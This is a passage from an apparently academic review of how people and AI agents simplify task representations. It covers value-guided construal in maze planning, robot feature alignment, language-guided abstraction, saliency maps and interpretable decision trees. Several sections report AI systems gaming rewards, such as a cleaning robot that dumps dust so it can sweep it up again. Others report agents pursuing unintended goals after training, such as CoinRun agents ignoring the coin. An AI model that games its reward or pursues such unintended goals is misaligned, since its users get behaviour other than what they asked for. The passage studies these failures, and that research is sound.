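Here δ is the reward minus the expected reward, η is the learning rate and w is the attention given to that feature. Suppose all values start at zero, η is 0.5, and a person gives shape a weight of 0.8 and colour and texture 0.1 each. If a green striped circle earns a reward of 1, the value of "circle" rises by 0.4 and the value of "green" by 0.05. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the person would ignore colour and texture, which is a state abstraction. The model doesn't explain how people decide where to direct their attention.

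In another experiment, people had to remember facts to do the task. They saw a face overlaid on a house and judged whether one of them looked old or young. Which one they had to judge depended on the previous trial, so the picture alone didn't determine the answer. Using brain scans, researchers found that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, was the only region from which they could decode every hidden part of the task's current state. They could not decode details there that no longer mattered. This is good evidence that the brain holds a simplified representation of a task, but the researchers had defined the task's 16 states themselves, so they knew what to look for.

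### Value-guided construal

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked which simplification of a task a person with limited mental resources should choose. Earlier theories mostly assumed that people have a complete representation of a task and save effort by searching through fewer plans. Ho and colleagues proposed that people also simplify their representation of the task, and they called this simplified representation a construal.

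In their model, a person knows a number of cause-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops me". A construal c is a subset of these. Each relationship i has a function fᵢ that gives more weight to the outcomes it allows, and the person predicts what an action will do by multiplying the functions in the construal:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ fᵢ(s′ | s, a), for all i in c.

A construal simplifies only what the person expects actions to do. The states, the actions and the standard of success stay the same. Every location in the room remains distinct, unlike in state abstraction, which merges states.

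The person then finds the best plan for the simplified task, π_c, and carries it out in the real one. The value of the representation is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

U(π_c) is the expected utility of following the plan in the real task, where a plan that looks perfect in the construal can still fail. For example, someone who ignores the couch behind them while pulling a coffee table across a room may back into the couch. C(c) is the cost of keeping the construal in mind, which Ho and colleagues set to the number of relationships in it.

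A small maze shows how the formula works. S is the start, G is the goal, and A, B and C are obstacles.

```
. . . . C .
B S . A . G
. . . . . .
```

Each move costs 1, including an attempt to walk into an obstacle. Future costs shrink by 1% per step, so walking into an obstacle forever costs about 100 in total. The table leaves out this discount's small effect on short paths.

| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Utility | Value after mental cost |
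|---|---|---|---|
| None | The person walks into A forever | −100 | −100 |
| A | Half the time the person takes the bottom row, and half the time gets stuck at C | −53 | −54 |
| A and C | The person takes the bottom row, in six moves | −6 | −8 |
| A, B and C | The same | −6 | −9 |

The best construal contains A and C. C matters even though the best path never touches it, because someone who ignores C may choose the top row. B never affects a sensible plan, so remembering it takes effort without improving the plan. Since each move and each obstacle included adds a penalty of 1, an obstacle is worth including only if noticing it saves more than one move on average.

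To allow for some randomness, the model assigns each construal a probability proportional to exp(VOR(c)/α). With α = 0.1, which Ho and colleagues fixed in advance, the construal with A and C is about 22,000 times as likely as the one with all three obstacles. The model predicts how aware people will be of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all construals that contain it.

### What people remember of a maze

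Ho and colleagues tested these predictions in four planning experiments with 825 people. In the first, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, each with seven obstacles and a fixed cross of walls in the middle. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that were relevant according to the model. The result was similar when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so that they had to plan the whole route in advance.

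Self-reports of awareness are fairly indirect evidence, so another experiment tested memory. People saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to say where it had been in the maze. The researchers designed these mazes to include obstacles like C, which affect the choice of route but lie far from the best path. The model predicted both how accurately people remembered the obstacles and how confident they were.

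People might remember some obstacles because they stand out or because the dot passed near them, so Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, new participants looked at the same patterns for the same time while doing a task that didn't involve planning. In the other, participants followed markers along a route an earlier participant had chosen. The construal model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both controls.

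In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse. The value-guided construal model predicted which obstacles people would look at and for how long. Ho and colleagues also compared it with ten other explanations, including simple distances and search methods in which people overlook an obstacle only because they never consider a path near it. On all nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined statistical model reduced the fit most or second most.

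A more flexible version of the model, in which people can revise their construal as they plan, explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in recall accuracy on the specially designed mazes. It explained 53% of the variation in awareness in the first experiment, and 30% of the variation in how long people pointed at obstacles in the original mazes. These figures describe averages over many people, so they don't measure how well the model predicts what any one person has in mind.

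### How people might find a good construal

A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues derived their predictions by solving every maze under every construal and testing each plan in the real maze. This takes far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles, so a person who did it would save no effort. Ho and colleagues knew this and presented the procedure as a standard for good construals, leaving open how people find them.

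In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) suggest that people build the construal while they plan. Their simulated planner starts with none of the movable obstacles in its construal. It imagines the next step, looks at the area just ahead, and adds any obstacle that is in the way. It may also forget obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

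In the small maze, this planner would first imagine going straight to the goal. It would notice A, add it and look for a way round. If it tried the top row first, it would find C and add that too, but if it happened to try the bottom row first, it would reach the goal without considering C. Value-guided construal predicts that people will nearly always represent C, while the Just-in-Time model predicts that only some of them will.

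Chen and colleagues fitted both models to Ho and colleagues' data. On the memory test, the correlation with people's answers was 0.95 for the Just-in-Time planner and 0.93 for the older model. The two models' predictions also correlated at 0.95 with each other, so this test hardly separates them. The differences were larger in two experiments where people couldn't see an obstacle until they pointed at it with the mouse. The planner's correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. But that setup suits the planner, which discovers obstacles one at a time. On 40 randomly generated mazes, the planner also represented fewer objects on average.

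The new model is a more believable account of what people do, because it doesn't require them to consider every construal. If it is right, two people who take the same route may have had different obstacles in mind, depending on which route each considered first. There may then be no single list of features that everyone treats as relevant, even for a simple maze.

### Attention spreads to nearby obstacles

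Under value-guided construal, people can pick out relevant obstacles wherever they are. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found that location makes a difference. They reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' datasets and ran a new experiment with 35 people. For each obstacle, they ranked the others by distance and tested whether people's awareness of those others predicted their awareness of that obstacle.

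In the first dataset, people who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29). People who were more aware of the two farthest obstacles were less aware of it (−0.13 for each). The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the construal model's predictions. People tended to notice irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones, and to be less aware of relevant obstacles with irrelevant neighbours.

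The researchers added this effect to the model as a "spotlight" that averages over nearby obstacles. If Pᵢ is the original probability that people include obstacle i, the new value is

½ · (Pᵢ + the average P of the obstacles within three squares).

An irrelevant obstacle's probability rises from 0 to 0.5 if its two neighbours are at 1, and a relevant obstacle's probability falls from 1 to 0.5 if its two neighbours are at 0. The model therefore now predicts the same awareness of both obstacles.

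The spotlight model fitted people's reports better in all three datasets. But in the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, people's awareness was closer to the original model's predictions. Eye movements don't explain this result, because participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the maze while planning, and eye tracking confirmed that they usually did.

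People were also faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the original model, though one might expect the opposite if a better construal made the task easier. The researchers suggest that other properties of the mazes, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, may explain this. The mazes were also easy, and people solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds without straying far from the shortest path.

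Ho and colleagues concluded that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally, which seems too strong in light of later work. Their formula is still a good guide to which obstacles people will notice, but people seem to reach their construals by shortcuts that depend on where things are and which plan comes to mind first. Apart from a ball-dropping task that Chen and colleagues also used, all this evidence comes from mazes that people can see in full or uncover with a mouse. People may plan a career or a software project differently.

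### Why a robot's features should match its users'

If people act on simplified views, anyone who tries to learn from their behaviour has to consider what they noticed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies value-guided construal in reverse, using a person's behaviour to infer what they were attending to. In one of its examples, a driver who attends only to the car they are overtaking may fail to plan for another car in the passing lane. An observer who assumed the driver had considered both cars might wrongly conclude that the driver didn't mind the risk.

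Robots that learn from people face the same difficulty. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and argued that many failures come from a mismatch between the features a robot uses and those its users care about. They describe a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it sweeps up, whose best policy is to dump the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again. If the amount collected is the robot's only feature, no reward based on that feature can capture that adding dust is bad.

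A missing feature can also make a robot misunderstand corrections. Suppose a robot carrying a mug of coffee represents only the length of its path and the angle of the mug, and its user pushes its arm away from a laptop. It has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it can only interpret the push as a preference about the path's length or the mug's angle. More such corrections could make its behaviour worse.

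Bobu and colleagues want a robot's representation to include everything relevant to the person, exclude what is irrelevant, take little human effort to teach, and be interpretable. They define a measure of alignment between the robot's representation φ_R and the person's, φ_H:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of dimensions in φ_R).

The sum runs over situations. F is the linear transformation that best turns the robot's numbers into the person's, and λ sets the penalty for extra numbers.

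Suppose the person cares whether the mug is upright and whether it is far from the laptop, each recorded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. These two features give four possible situations. A robot that records exactly these features has no error and scores −2λ. A robot that also records an unrelated fact, such as the colour of the table, can ignore that fact when translating, so it still has no error but scores −3λ. A robot that records only whether the mug is upright can't predict the distance, so its best guess is 0. That guess is off by 1 in each of the four situations, which gives a score of −4 − λ. This robot beats the two-feature robot only if λ is above 4.

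This measure doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the robot's features. A robot could store the sum and the difference of the two features instead, like the rotated codes that make disentanglement difficult. F can undo this mixing, so the robot would still score −2λ, but neither number would represent a single feature the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could show people examples labelled with its translated features, but recognise that people may also need tools such as language or pictures to understand the translation. They offer no practical way to find the representation that maximises alignment, and nobody can observe φ_H directly.

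The few experiments in Bobu and colleagues' review that measured something similar support the general idea. In one, a robot that people had taught one feature at a time had about a third of the alignment error of a robot that used its raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the two robots had similar errors. Bobu and colleagues concluded that more structured representations are usually better aligned but take more human effort to build.

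A robot can represent what its user cares about without copying the user's attention. It should not overlook an obstacle because the user did, or track an irrelevant one because it is near something important. Bobu and colleagues also consider cases where a robot has useful information that the person lacks, such as the location of a tool, and should share it.

### Language-guided abstraction

Listing every relevant object by hand is slow, and a demonstration may not show which objects matter. Peng and colleagues used a language model's general knowledge to make the list. Their four-step method, language-guided abstraction, starts with a request in words, such as "Bring me the fruit", and a small number of demonstrations.

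1. **Name the features.** Software divides the camera image into objects and gives each a name and a position. The result might be a list containing water, an orange and a drill.
2. **Select the relevant ones.** A language model reads the request and decides which features to keep. In this case it keeps the orange.
3. **Rebuild the scene.** An image editor sets the pixels of the relevant objects to 1 and all other pixels to 0. This produces a mask that shows where the orange is and hides everything else.
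4. **Train a policy.** A neural network learns to produce the demonstrated actions from the masked scenes.

If s is the scene, ℓ the request, a the demonstrated action and f the first three steps together, training minimises the average of

‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖².

The policy π does not receive the request. When someone asks for a different object, the mask changes, and a policy that has learned to pick up whatever the mask shows may still work.

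The list of selected features is readable and accurately shows which objects can affect the robot. If the language model leaves an object out, the object is removed from the policy's input and can't affect what the robot does. This is a stronger guarantee than a concept bottleneck gives when its scores can carry hidden information. But the mask still contains the outline of each selected object, so a reader can't tell from the list whether the robot responds to the object's position, size or shape. Peng and colleagues also tried a version in which the policy received the original image along with the mask, which loses the guarantee because the image still contains the omitted objects.

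### What the robot experiments found

Most of the experiments took place in a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 received the request and a description of the simulator, then answered yes or no for each kind of object, colour or texture, so checking them all takes 110 answers. The simulator supplied the correct outlines and names of all the objects, so the experiments tested how well GPT-4 selected features, but did not test object recognition in real images.

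In nine of the 13 tasks, the robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. In two it had to rotate an object, and in the other two it had to sweep one object along without touching another. Some requests were simple, such as for a red heart. Others required general knowledge, such as for a consonant in a warm colour or something to drink water out of.

Peng and colleagues recruited 18 people from around MIT. Each person chose the relevant features for the same tasks twice, once by typing their own lists and once by editing GPT-4's. Half started with each method. The researchers trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each on 20 new scenes. They also trained two policies by ordinary imitation, giving them the request and the full image. One had extra demonstrations with random noise added, and the other also received the outlines of all the objects.

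The selected features determined which scenes the policies were trained on. For "something that can hold water", a list might include pans, bowls and containers, and the training scenes would feature those objects. If the list omitted bowls, the policy might fail in scenes that contained one. If it included objects that can't hold water, some demonstrations would be wasted. Three of the paper's authors decided which objects belonged in the test scenes, so the success rate partly measures agreement with their judgement.

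Policies with selected features succeeded more often than the two ordinary policies at every number of demonstrations. GPT-4's feature lists worked about as well as the lists people wrote, and people spent significantly less time on the task when they used GPT-4 (p < 0.001). Object outlines alone can't explain the advantage, because one of the ordinary policies also had them.

Two further experiments tested how well the policies handled change, using 50 demonstrations for each task. In the first, a policy could be trained on red and blue objects and then tested on pink ones, or tested with an extra object in the scene. Policies that used the mask did better than both ordinary imitation and a policy that received GPT-4's selection only as words. The words are easier for people to read, but the mask also gives the policy the objects' locations.

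In the second experiment, each training scene contained either a tomato or an apple, and the request named it. The test scenes contained both, and some requests asked only for a fruit. Language-guided abstraction again did better than ordinary imitation, including on requests that hadn't appeared in training.

Peng and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot that had to bring fruit to a person and put a drink in a recycling bin, with distractions such as brushes and drills on the table. They trained it on one demonstration of each task and then changed the scene, for example by replacing a soda can with a water bottle. The robot completed both tasks consistently. It mostly failed because the software found an object but couldn't describe it properly.

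### Limits of selecting features from words

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is much weaker than current language models, so these results are a poor guide to how well today's models can select features. A better model would still depend on the software that finds and names the objects. Peng and colleagues assume that each relevant feature is visible in a single scene, that software can separate it from its surroundings, and that language can express it. They say relative position may be difficult to capture this way.

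That could be a serious problem for tasks like the small maze. C is relevant because of its position, which a description of the object wouldn't reveal. In the simulator, GPT-4 judged kinds of objects and colours without seeing how they were arranged. It could keep a pan when the request said not to touch the pan, but it couldn't tell that an unmentioned object was blocking the route. If the mask hid that object, the policy couldn't avoid it. Ho and colleagues' formula would reveal the mistake, because it evaluates each simplification by its consequences in the real task. Raman and colleagues' selection of questions by Q-values also ties relevance to consequences, but it first needs estimates of those consequences.

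### Correcting the chosen features

People can catch some mistakes by reading the list before training starts. In the robot experiments, though, policies based on edited lists performed about as well as those based on GPT-4's own lists. Peng and colleagues consider editing useful mainly when mistakes have serious consequences or when users want different things. For example, "something from a typical kitchen" may mean different objects to different people.

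Editing a list works less well if nobody thinks of the missing feature until the robot does something wrong. Bobu and colleagues describe ways for a robot to detect the gap itself. It can check whether any combination of its current features would explain a person's corrections, and lower its confidence if none does. In the mug example, path length and angle would explain little about repeated pushes away from the laptop. But it may be hard for the robot to tell whether it lacks a feature or the person's corrections are just inconsistent, especially if that person has never trained a robot before. More corrections help distinguish the two, but a robot that has to respond immediately may not have time to collect them.

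Once people know that a feature is missing, they can teach it without defining it in words. One way is to give the robot what Bobu and colleagues call a feature trace. The person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to well away from it. Every earlier point on the path should have a higher value for "close to the laptop" than every later point. A trace with 20 points gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons, which a neural network can use to learn the feature. The person knows what the feature is supposed to mean because they taught it, but they still have to check that the network learned "close to the laptop" and not, say, "close to the edge of the table".

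## What a list of relevant features leaves out

Suppose the robot carrying the coffee has learned the right feature, so that its list now includes "close to the laptop". The robot needs this feature whether it should keep the mug away from the laptop or set the mug down beside it. A person who reads the list can't tell which of these tasks the robot has learned.

### Fetching and avoiding the same object

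The same object is relevant to "fetch the fruit" and "keep away from the fruit". Language-guided abstraction should therefore produce the same mask for both, and a policy that receives only the mask could not carry out both requests. Peng and colleagues train on demonstrations of each task, which would show whether the robot should approach the fruit. The trained network then encodes the goal, which is missing from the list of features that people read.

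Bisimulation, a stricter way of choosing features, doesn't solve this. It requires merged states to match in their rewards and transitions. Suppose the reward for fetching the fruit is R, which is 1 for touching it and 0 otherwise, and the reward for avoiding it is −R. For any action, two states have the same reward under R exactly when they have the same reward under −R, and actions have the same effects in both tasks. Any abstraction that passes the test for fetching therefore also passes it for avoiding.

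*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pair of agents, one that has to catch balls and one that has to avoid them. In one situation both move right, the catcher to reach the middle ball and the avoider to escape the left one. Many explanation methods look for the parts of the image that an agent needs in order to choose the action it did. Since both agents move right, these methods would highlight the same parts for both.

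Yang and colleagues instead train a mask to minimise |r − r′|, where r is the agent's reward when it sees the whole image and r′ is its reward when it sees only the masked image. This mask could highlight a different ball for each agent. But the result is still a highlighted image, and with only one ball, it could look the same for both agents.

### How many rules fit one list

With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ possible situations. A decision rule answers yes or no in each, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible rules.

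| Features | Situations | Possible rules | Rules that use every feature | Rules left if each feature's direction is also known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 218 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 64,594 | 114 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 4,294,642,034 | 6,894 |

Knowing that all three features on a list are relevant rules out only 38 of the 256 rules. Knowing each feature's direction helps much more. If each feature can only change the answer from no to yes, nine rules remain. A yes may require all three features, at least two of them, or at least one. It may also require one particular feature together with at least one of the others, or either one particular feature or both of the others. These last two patterns each give three rules, one for each choice of the particular feature.

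Some features don't change the output in a consistent direction. In the staircase lamp example, moving one switch up turns the lamp on or off depending on the other switch.

In practice, people don't consider billions of rules, because they interpret the list in light of what they requested. Someone who asked for fruit and sees "fruit" on the list will reasonably assume that the robot will fetch it, even though the list would look the same if the robot had learned to avoid fruit.

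### Which of the five questions selection answers

| Question | What a list of relevant features provides |
|---|---|
| What matters? | An answer, if people can read the items and know what they are relevant to |
| What counts as success? | No answer, since fetching and avoiding share a list |
| What do actions do? | No answer; the list may include the gripper, but not how often it slips |
| How should the agent choose? | A narrower set of possible rules |
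| Why, and within what limits? | No answer; "age" would be on the list for MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but not the damage to teeth |

A list of objects may not fully answer even the first question, because it leaves out relations such as which object blocks the robot's way. A designer could add each relation as a feature, but with the 29 kinds of object in Peng and colleagues' simulator, a single relation such as "in front of" has 29 × 28 = 812 possible ordered pairs.

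A list of relevant features also leaves out order. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular sequence. Five spheres can be visited in 5! = 120 orders, and a list of the spheres would be the same for all of them.

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers can make one by blurring a small region and measuring how much the output changes. The map is roughly a list of relevant regions. Researchers have often used such maps to explain what game-playing agents have learned.

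Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: the objects that are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. A saliency map provides evidence about the first part only. People usually infer the rest from watching the agent play.

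The researchers tested some of these inferences with versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps can highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it grew weaker when they moved left and stronger when they moved right. It didn't return to its original pattern when the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the left, so it depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

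In Amidar, where the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every few steps
- replacing it with random numbers
- fixing it at one value
- counting down from 3,000

The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Across the experiments with this type of map, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly marked the score as relevant, since changing the score affected how the agent played. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score, and it looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.

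They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. They found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect.

These experiments covered only two games and one kind of agent. A score that counts down from 3,000 is also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its poor play may be partly due to the unfamiliar score and may reveal little about how it normally uses the score. Still, the results support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use saliency maps to suggest explanations and then test those explanations in other ways.

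### Agents that succeed in training and then do something else

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.1% of the changed levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

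Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them in a way that fits a goal its designers didn't intend. Shah and colleagues define "goal" by the agent's behaviour and don't require the agent to represent a goal internally. They contrast goal misgeneralisation with a loss of skill, as when one agent got stuck after they turned its view upside down.

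The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. But in the training levels, the coin's position and the end of the level gave the same information, so the agent could use either. In Kohavi and John's terms, each was only weakly relevant. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

An accurate list of the features the agent used would probably have exposed this mistake, because the coin would have been missing or marked as unimportant. In other cases the agent uses the right features in the wrong way. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, which each required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining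 chests, which only delayed its reward. Keys and chests are relevant features in both the intended behaviour and the actual one.

Shah and colleagues give another example, in which an agent collects apples and has to avoid monsters. Shields protect the agent from the monsters but earn no reward. The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

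The same thing can happen with a language model. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. The intended rule was to ask one question per unknown. Gopher behaved as if it also had to ask at least one question every time, so when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Both rules use the same feature, the number of unknowns, and they differ only when there are no unknowns, which none of the examples covered.

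The last column of the table is a judgement based on how these tasks work, since the papers did not test it.

| Intended behaviour | Behaviour in the test | Would an accurate list of the agent's features reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Ran to the right-hand end | Probably, because the coin would be missing or unimportant |
| Visit spheres in the rewarded order | Followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order, despite losing reward | Probably, because the agent's recent rewards would be missing |
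| Open chests | Collected surplus keys first | No |
| Collect shields while monsters remain | Continued after the monsters were gone | Probably not, because monsters, shields and apples all matter either way |
| Ask about each unknown | Asked at least one question | No |

### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

These examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second stage of training with another object. Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, giving 276 possible pairs. Each agent tried 100 mazes for each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it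 reached first.

Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents weren't choosing at random.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly chose crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. So a list that contains both colour and shape doesn't show which one an agent will follow when they conflict.

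Earlier training also continued to affect what an agent valued, which someone who looked only at the latest training task would miss. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red one still valued blue. If both objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the value the agent placed on that feature and made the agent less likely to learn the new feature.

### Adding a direction and a weight to each feature

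Brown and Young's results also show that a richer list can explain a lot. In their model, an object's value is the sum of one number for its colour and another for its shape. The probability that an agent reaches object A before object B is

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1).

If an agent values red at 1, blue at 0, crosses at 2 and rings at −1, a blue cross is worth 2 and a red ring 0. The agent should then reach the cross first with probability e²/(1 + e² + e⁰), or about 79%. The 1 in the denominator allows for the agent reaching neither object.

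The researchers compared the predicted probabilities with the agents' actual choices. Giving each agent ten values, one per feature, achieved about 88% of the improvement over random guessing that came from giving each agent 24 values, one per object. A single model with 57 fitted numbers also predicted most of the agents' preferences from their training histories alone.

The signs of the values partly distinguish fetching from avoiding. A feature with a positive value attracts the agent, and one with a negative value makes the agent less likely to go for an object. But adding these values turns the list into a decision rule. The rule is short because the agent only chooses between objects and the values of colour and shape are mostly additive. It would not describe an agent that should collect shields only while monsters remain. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, trained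 it once for each combination of objects, and tested it only in mazes.

A plain list can still be very useful when it reveals a feature that the agent shouldn't use. People can then remove that feature from the input or vary it during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses readable rules in a similar way. In its case study, the goal is always in the top right corner of a grid during training, and the lava that the agent must avoid never moves. The policy is a decision tree, so people can inspect it to check whether the agent has learned the location instead of the goal. A later version of the policy handles random goal and lava positions and is still readable.

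### Decision trees with questions in plain language

A decision tree can make both the features and the rule readable. In *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023) built trees from yes-or-no questions for two tasks, finding incoherent answers that fourth-grade students had written to maths questions and deciding which scientific abstracts belonged in a review of farming and climate change.

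The researchers had ChatGPT suggest questions based on 21 examples from each task, and they combined similar questions by hand. ChatGPT then answered these questions for a tenth of the training texts. The researchers used its answers to train BERT, a much smaller language model, to answer the same questions and new ones. They then selected the most useful questions and trained a decision tree on BERT's answers, sometimes adding features that experts had designed, such as the length of a student's answer.

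The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the right cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Incoherent answers | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023, with the best prompt | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| BERT, reading the text directly | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| BERT with the questions and expert features | 76.5 | 73.6 |
| Tree with the questions only | 55.6 | 62.3 |
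| Tree with expert features only | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Tree with both | 78.1 | 67.8 |

A readable tree therefore matched or beat BERT applied directly to the text. But much of its success came from the expert features, especially on the students' answers, and the plain-language questions alone did much worse.

BERT's answers to the questions were also less reliable than they looked. On 100 examples from the abstracts task, they matched an expert's answers only 68% of the time, and only 43% of the time when the expert answered no. If a decision depended on three such answers and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 31% of the time (0.68³). The tree also received probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so its inputs could contain information that the questions' wording didn't describe, as happens with leaky concepts.

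The trees don't show why their rules work. One tree checks whether an abstract discusses the link between farming practices and climate change, then whether it contains a word beginning with "convent". Of the abstracts that reach this point and contain such a word, 158 belong in the review and 28 don't. A reader might guess that these papers compare new methods with conventional farming, but the tree doesn't include this reason or a warning that the pattern may not hold for another collection of papers.

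### When a tree becomes too large to read

Urrutia and colleagues limited these trees to a depth of five so that practitioners could understand them. They didn't test whether practitioners could, and they left the question of which explanations practitioners prefer to future work. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 tests and 2ᵈ endings, so a depth of five allows up to 31 tests and 32 endings. The two trees that combined the questions with expert features used 25 and 22 features. A version based only on words and phrases could be ten levels deep, which allows up to 1,023 tests.

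To learn why the tree rejected one student's answer, a person has to read at most five tests, even if the whole tree is large. But predicting its decisions in general, or checking that it never rejects an answer just for being short, may require reading every path. So a tree may be readable for the first purpose but not for the others, and these experiments don't show where the limit is for any of them.

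The number of tests in a tree also depends on what each test can express. Checking whether an odd number of four features are true requires all 15 tests in a tree of depth four, because the answer always depends on every feature, yet the rule can be stated in one English sentence. A large tree may therefore mean that the task is complicated, or only that yes-or-no tests on single features describe it poorly.

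### What a test of a full account would require

Different uses of an explanation require different tests. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared three uses of explanations that give each feature a weight: checking whether a system used a forbidden feature, predicting its decision, and predicting how the decision would change if the input changed. Faithfulness was important for the first two. Robustness, meaning roughly that similar inputs get similar explanations, was more important for the third. The researchers first saw this with simulated users and then confirmed it with real people. They also found that people's limited mental effort affected how much they used complex explanations.

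A good score on one of these tests therefore doesn't establish that people understand the whole task. To test a full account, researchers could give it to people who haven't seen the agent and ask them about each part:

1. **What matters?** Readers say which changes to a situation could alter the agent's action. Researchers then make those changes.
2. **What counts as success?** Readers choose between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Researchers then separate the two.
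3. **What do actions do?** Readers predict the result of an action, including how often it will fail.
4. **How does the agent choose?** Readers predict its actions in new situations, especially ones where relevant features conflict.
5. **Why, and within what limits?** Readers identify conditions in which the rule should stop working, and explain why. Researchers then test the agent in those conditions and check the explanation against independent evidence.

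Readers' answers have to be compared with what the agent and its environment do, because readers may agree on a convincing but mistaken account. Other participants should receive only the list of features, or only the original request. Without these comparison groups, good answers might reflect only common sense, such as assuming that a robot with "fruit" on its list is meant to fetch it.

The choice of test situations also matters. Three yes-or-no features produce only eight situations, so researchers can test them all. With twenty features there are more than a million, and researchers would have to look for situations in which plausible accounts of the agent predict different behavior, such as a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along.

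## Tasks written as logic, programs and language

A list of relevant features omits what actions do, what counts as success and the order in which steps must happen. Hand-written descriptions in early AI could cover all three, but a person had to choose every symbol. Some newer methods derive the symbols from what a robot can already do. Others let people state a goal as a small state machine, a program or a sentence that a computer can run.

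### Building symbols from skills

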